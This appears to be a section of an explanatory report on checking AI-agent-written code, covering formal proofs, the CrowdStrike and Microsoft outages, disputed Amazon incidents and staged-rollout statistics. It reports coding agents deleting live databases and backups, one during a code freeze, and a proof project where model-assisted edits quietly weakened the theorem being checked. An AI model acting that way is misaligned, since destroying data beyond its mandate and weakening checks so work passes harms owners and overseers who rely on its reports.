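The best agent on Vero was GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects, so a gate that required every proof would have accepted only those 27. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, although it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. The unproved specifications often depended on facts about the whole project that the agents had not worked out. The VeriContest result comes from Vempaty and colleagues' own system, and they report 5.5% for GPT-5.5 under different conditions.

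### What a proof leaves out

If the specification is right and the tools work, a proof catches every regression in the properties it covers, but it may catch none in other properties. If 80% of regressions break a proved property and there are no other checks, 20% escape, the same share as with tests that catch 80%.

Specifications often leave out speed. A sorting function can meet its full specification by trying every possible arrangement until it finds the right one, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that its agent verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems, but only six of those solutions passed the ordinary tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. The researchers had translated the solutions to Python, which may explain some of the slowness. On Vero, agents sometimes chose a slower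 method because it was easier to prove correct.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem specifies what xv6 may print on the screen, but doesn't require it to print anything. A kernel that did nothing would satisfy it, much as an empty list satisfies the incomplete sorting specification, so they ran xv6 to confirm that it responds. They haven't proved that one program can't obtain another's data. The theorem also assumes that the real processor behaves like the existing model they used, in which they found and fixed a bug.

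Proof tools can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let Lean accept a false proof. For one unusual input, Lean's mathematical definition of a text function gave an empty result, while the compiled function returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The bug was outside Lean's small checker and mattered only because the proof used an option that also relies on the compiler. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, and its list included this one. A merge gate should therefore reject any proof that relies on assumptions outside an approved list, as Vero does.

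Machine-checked proofs don't show whether users want what the specification describes. A formal specification does remove the need for a model to judge whether code matches prose, as in Abenhaïm's refactoring, but someone still has to write requirements such as the web shop's gift card rule into it.

### Proving it again

*ProofCoder* (2026) notes that a change to a program or its specification can invalidate existing proofs. The repair may be small if the change only reorganises the code. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) reports that adding one name to each of 139 broken proofs fixed 109 of them. But the sample was limited to proofs that suited this repair, so the result doesn't show how hard re-proving is in general.

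New requirements are harder because the theorem itself changes. Suppose the web shop, which sorts products by price, decides to put sold-out products last. The old condition, that no price is lower than the one before, is now wrong. Someone has to replace it, and the agent has to write new code and a new proof. Other proofs may also fail. For example, a function that finds the lowest price by reading the first product is wrong if the cheapest product has sold out. Its failed proof would reveal a problem that a test might miss, but the agent would have to fix the function before the change could merge.

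At seL4's original rate, proving 100 new lines would take about 50 working days. At xv6's average rate, a project like Kaashoek and Zeldovich's would take about a day and a half. Neither rate reliably predicts the time maintenance takes, because changing one condition can break the proofs of thousands of unchanged lines. Ye and colleagues leave testing agents on maintenance to future work. A full run of Philipp's verifier takes hours, so a project that merges thirty changes a day would have to limit each recheck to the parts the change affects.

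Re-proving also gives an agent a chance to weaken the theorem. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project in which ChatGPT helped with proofs. A later comparison with the original plan showed that definitions, assumptions and claims had changed over a series of edits that had each seemed acceptable. The proof checker worked correctly throughout, but it had no record of which parts the model was allowed to change.

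*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) suggests that people review the theorems and the definitions those theorems use, which are much shorter than the proofs. A project could let agents change code and proofs freely, but require a person's approval for any change to a theorem, a definition it uses or the list of permitted assumptions. How much people have to review would then depend on how often the requirements change, not on how much code the agents write.

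## Production failures after automated checks had passed

A proof covers only the properties that someone has written down, and most software has no proofs. Some faults will therefore get past every check before a change merges, so companies need protection that works after release. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without such protection. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows computers were caught in restart loops.

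### CrowdStrike: 21 inputs defined, 20 supplied

People and conventional software, not an AI agent, produced this update. It belongs here because an automatic validator approved it, and the validator and the update relied on the same wrong description of the code.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the trouble began in February 2024 with a new feature for monitoring how programs on the same computer exchange data. CrowdStrike could send out detection rules for this feature without changing Falcon's code. A definitions file listed 21 inputs that a rule could examine, but the code supplied only 20.

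The tests missed the mismatch because they never used the last input. CrowdStrike ran 12 fixed automatic test cases with rules that engineers had chosen by hand. Every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position. Falcon could apply these rules without reading the 21st input, so its absence caused no error. A stress test in March also used a rule that matched any value.

CrowdStrike then released four updates for the feature between 5 March and 24 April. All of them worked because they also had wildcards in the 21st position, so they could not trigger the fault. Their success made the feature look safe, but even a hundred more updates like them would not have revealed the fault.

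One of the two rules in the July update required a specific value for the 21st input. The validator checked the rule against the definitions file, which also determined what engineers could enter when they wrote rules. The file listed 21 inputs, so the validator approved the rule. Falcon then tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. The code didn't check the list's length, so Falcon read memory beyond the end of the list and Windows crashed.

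An agent can cause the same kind of failure by writing both code and tests from one mistaken specification. CrowdStrike could have exposed the fault by loading the new rule into a test copy of Falcon and triggering it, because that would have tested the rule against Falcon's real code instead of the description. A test that put a specific value in each position in turn would also have exposed it. CrowdStrike has since added both kinds of test, and now checks the number of inputs both when it builds the program and while the program runs.

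### Why the update went everywhere at once

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes the rules as configuration data, not code, and they were meant to respond to new attacks quickly.

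CrowdStrike says it was confident in the July update because of the test in March, its trust in the validator, and the earlier successful releases. None of the three involved running a rule that used the 21st input.

The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, and any Windows computer running Falcon version 7.11 or later that was online during that time could receive it. Since Falcon crashed the next time Windows notified it of the relevant activity, releasing the file to a few hundred machines first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, a short enough delay even for an urgent security update.

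Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar gap more than a year later. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that it released software gradually but sent configuration changes to data centres in hundreds of cities at once. One such change caused an outage of just over two hours in November 2025. Another, made to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes in December. Cloudflare then decided to release configuration changes gradually too. A project that lets agents merge without review should do the same with every change that can alter how its product behaves, including configuration changes.

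### Outages blamed on AI

The most prominent outages that reporters have linked to AI-assisted changes happened at Amazon. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents on the company's shopping site within a week in early March. In the worst, customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

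Accounts differ on what part AI played:

| Question | Reports based on internal documents | Amazon's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | A briefing note listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025; someone deleted the line before the meeting | Only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
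| Did the approval rules change? | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirement |
| Was the meeting unusual? | A senior vice-president asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting for a "deep dive" | It was a routine weekly review |

Amazon says that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. That change would be AI-assisted but contain no AI-written code, so the two accounts in the first row contradict each other less than they seem to. They also cover different periods, since the deleted line concerned a trend over several months and Amazon's denial covers incidents from a single week.

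The disagreement over approval is harder to reconcile. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the rule as new and specific to AI, but Amazon calls such reports false. Perhaps a manager announced a rule that the company never adopted, or one that applied to only some teams. Roytburg cites CNBC's report that Amazon planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Stripe and Meta already require human approval for their agents' changes, so such a rule would not be unusual.

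Amazon makes AI coding tools and has an interest in playing down their part in outages. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* describes how the company also disputed an earlier report that its tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division. But a deleted line in a briefing note is weak evidence of what caused any particular failure. Without a technical analysis like CrowdStrike's, outsiders can't tell which checks the changes had passed or whether a careful reviewer would have stopped them. The Amazon incidents therefore don't show that unreviewed AI-written code caused an outage, and in the one case Amazon describes, a person was in charge and trusted the tool.

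AI may have contributed less directly to a series of outages in November 2026. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that companies are rushing to repair them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked badly implemented repairs to failures at several banks and the US National Security Agency (NSA). One security specialist told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime.

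This explanation is tentative. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* reports that Warner called his assessment preliminary, and that the NSA attributed its own disruption to scheduled maintenance without mentioning AI. Herbert Lin of Stanford said nobody yet knew whether the failures had a common cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). If Warner is right, the problem was a large number of changes with too little testing, which could happen whether people or agents wrote the repairs.

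### Comparing the new version with the old

CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages too, sending each set to a test group and then to successively larger "rings" of customers. It waits after each step to collect data on crashes, performance and false alarms.

Users who still have the old version provide a comparison. Suppose the web shop releases a new checkout on a Friday and errors rise by a fifth over the weekend. The new code may be faulty, or weekend shoppers may mistype more card numbers. If the shop randomly assigns users to the two versions and compares them over the same hours, the weekend affects both groups, so a remaining difference in errors points to the new code.

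A release system can automatically return all users to the old version if the new version's error rate exceeds the old one's by more than a set amount. This is called a rollback. It takes the bad change away from users, whereas the Kitchen Loop's pause gates can stop new work but leave merged changes in place.

The shop can also copy live requests to both versions and compare the answers, while customers see only the old version's answer. This can reveal wrong results that return no error, such as a new checkout charging $45 for a gift card when the old one charges $50. As with Bun's translation, the comparison works best when a change should leave every answer the same. The copied requests must have no lasting effects, or the shop would charge customers twice.

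### How many users a 1% stage needs

Suppose the new checkout fails on one request in 10,000, and 1% of users receive it. If the failures are independent, the chance that m requests all avoid the fault is

(1 − 0.0001)^m.

The chance of missing the fault falls to 5% after about 30,000 requests. If each user makes ten requests a day, a one-day stage needs 3,000 users to reach that number. If the stage includes 1% of users, the shop needs 300,000 users in total.

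That is the easy case, where the fault causes a kind of crash the old version never produced and one crash is enough to raise the alarm. If the system waits for five crashes, so that one broken computer can't stop a release, the stage needs about 92,000 requests, or 9,200 users.

Ordinary errors are much harder to detect. Suppose the old checkout already fails on one request in 1,000, perhaps because of lost connections, and the new fault adds one failure in 10,000. In 30,000 requests, the shop would expect 30 errors with the old version and 33 with the new one. The count varies by five or six by chance, which hides the three extra errors. The stage needs about 1.1 million requests to detect the increase 95% of the time while wrongly stopping 5% of good changes.

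| How the fault appears | Users needed in a one-day 1% stage | Total users needed |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of crash, on random requests | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| A new kind of crash, always for the same one user in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| More of an error that already affects one request in 1,000 | About 110,000 | About 11 million |
| A wrong answer that monitoring doesn't check | No number is enough | No number is enough |

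In the second row, extra requests from the same people don't help. For example, if the fault affects only customers who use a particular bank, the stage has to include one of those customers.

A shop with 300,000 users could detect the fault in the third row by extending the stage to more than five weeks. But at the Kitchen Loop's rate of 150 merges a week, over 700 more changes would be waiting by then. If the shop released them in batches instead, it would learn that a batch was faulty but not which change caused the fault, and a rollback would remove the good changes too.

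Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of good releases will trigger at least one. Stricter limits would reduce false alarms, but detecting a real fault would then take even more users. Staged release is therefore very good at catching faults like CrowdStrike's, which crashed machines almost at once, but poor at catching rare faults in products with few users.

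### A fault that stayed dormant for three months

A rollout stage also reveals only the problems that occur under the conditions it includes. On 12 November 2026, a failure in the servers that route traffic to Microsoft 365 disrupted email and other services for nearly 24 hours. A repair that Microsoft had begun to release in July caused the failure. Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says bug undetected in data centres since July triggered worldwide outage* quotes a Microsoft executive who said the repair went through "safe deployment" over several weeks, "during which time no issues were observed".

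A Microsoft repair made tasks queue for a shared resource when a server was busy, which could eventually make the server stop responding. Microsoft's load tests missed this because they used older machines with fewer processor cores, and the fault was worse on newer ones, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Then an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, onto the company's email servers. Nearly 14% of the email servers' capacity was already out of service, so each remaining server would have had about 16% more work even without the Teams traffic.

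As servers failed, traffic moved to the healthy ones and overloaded them too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). A separate mechanism meant to contain the failure did not work.

Microsoft could not simply roll back, because the faulty change was months old. Engineers had to build an update that restored the earlier behaviour, then take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes, but rapid development by agents would make this kind of recovery harder. At 150 merges a week, nearly 2,000 later changes would accumulate in three months, and some might depend on the one engineers needed to remove.

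A longer stage in July would have helped only if it had included a similar surge. Microsoft could have created one by sending extra traffic to a few of its newest servers, then compared the old and new versions under that load. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the company now plans smaller failure zones and changes to how it redistributes traffic, which would limit the damage even from undetected faults.

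### Damage that rollback leaves behind

Some faults never show up in error rates. Suppose a change to a web shop drops the apartment number whenever a customer edits an address. Every page loads and orders go through, but a week later the first parcels come back undelivered. Rolling back the code stops further losses but does not restore the missing numbers. A backup from before the change contains them but lacks the past week's orders.

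To catch slow corruption like this, the shop would have to check the stored data as well as the running program. It could compare a sample of addresses before and after each edit, or match its payment records against the bank's every night. These checks resemble the Kitchen Loop's tests of account balances, except that they run on real customers' data. The shop could also keep the old value whenever a record changes, so that it could repair corrupted records.

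Rare security holes, such as the unsafe database commands in Shukla and colleagues' experiment, can be even harder to notice. The new version's error rate will match the old one's until an attacker finds the hole, and even a million normal requests provide almost no evidence about an input that no normal customer would type. The current rush of repairs illustrates how many flaws can survive in working systems. Forlini cites a CNBC report that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Security scans, fuzzing and deliberate attacks are better ways to find such holes than waiting for customers to encounter them.

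Even a prompt rollback may come too late. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again on restarting, before they could download the corrected one. At first, someone had to repair those machines one at a time, and some encrypted machines also required a recovery key. It took ten days for about 99% of the usual number of computers to come back online. A rollback also can't recall leaked personal data, reverse a payment that has left the company or restore a deleted database that has no backup.

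Agents with access to live systems can cause production failures without merging any code. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, concedes that he can't point to an outage caused by AI-written code, but he describes two deletions by agents. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In April 2026, another agent deleted a startup's live database and all its volume backups in nine seconds with a single command. Withholding permission to delete live data protects against such a command, while staged release does not. A backup that the agent's account cannot reach makes recovery possible.
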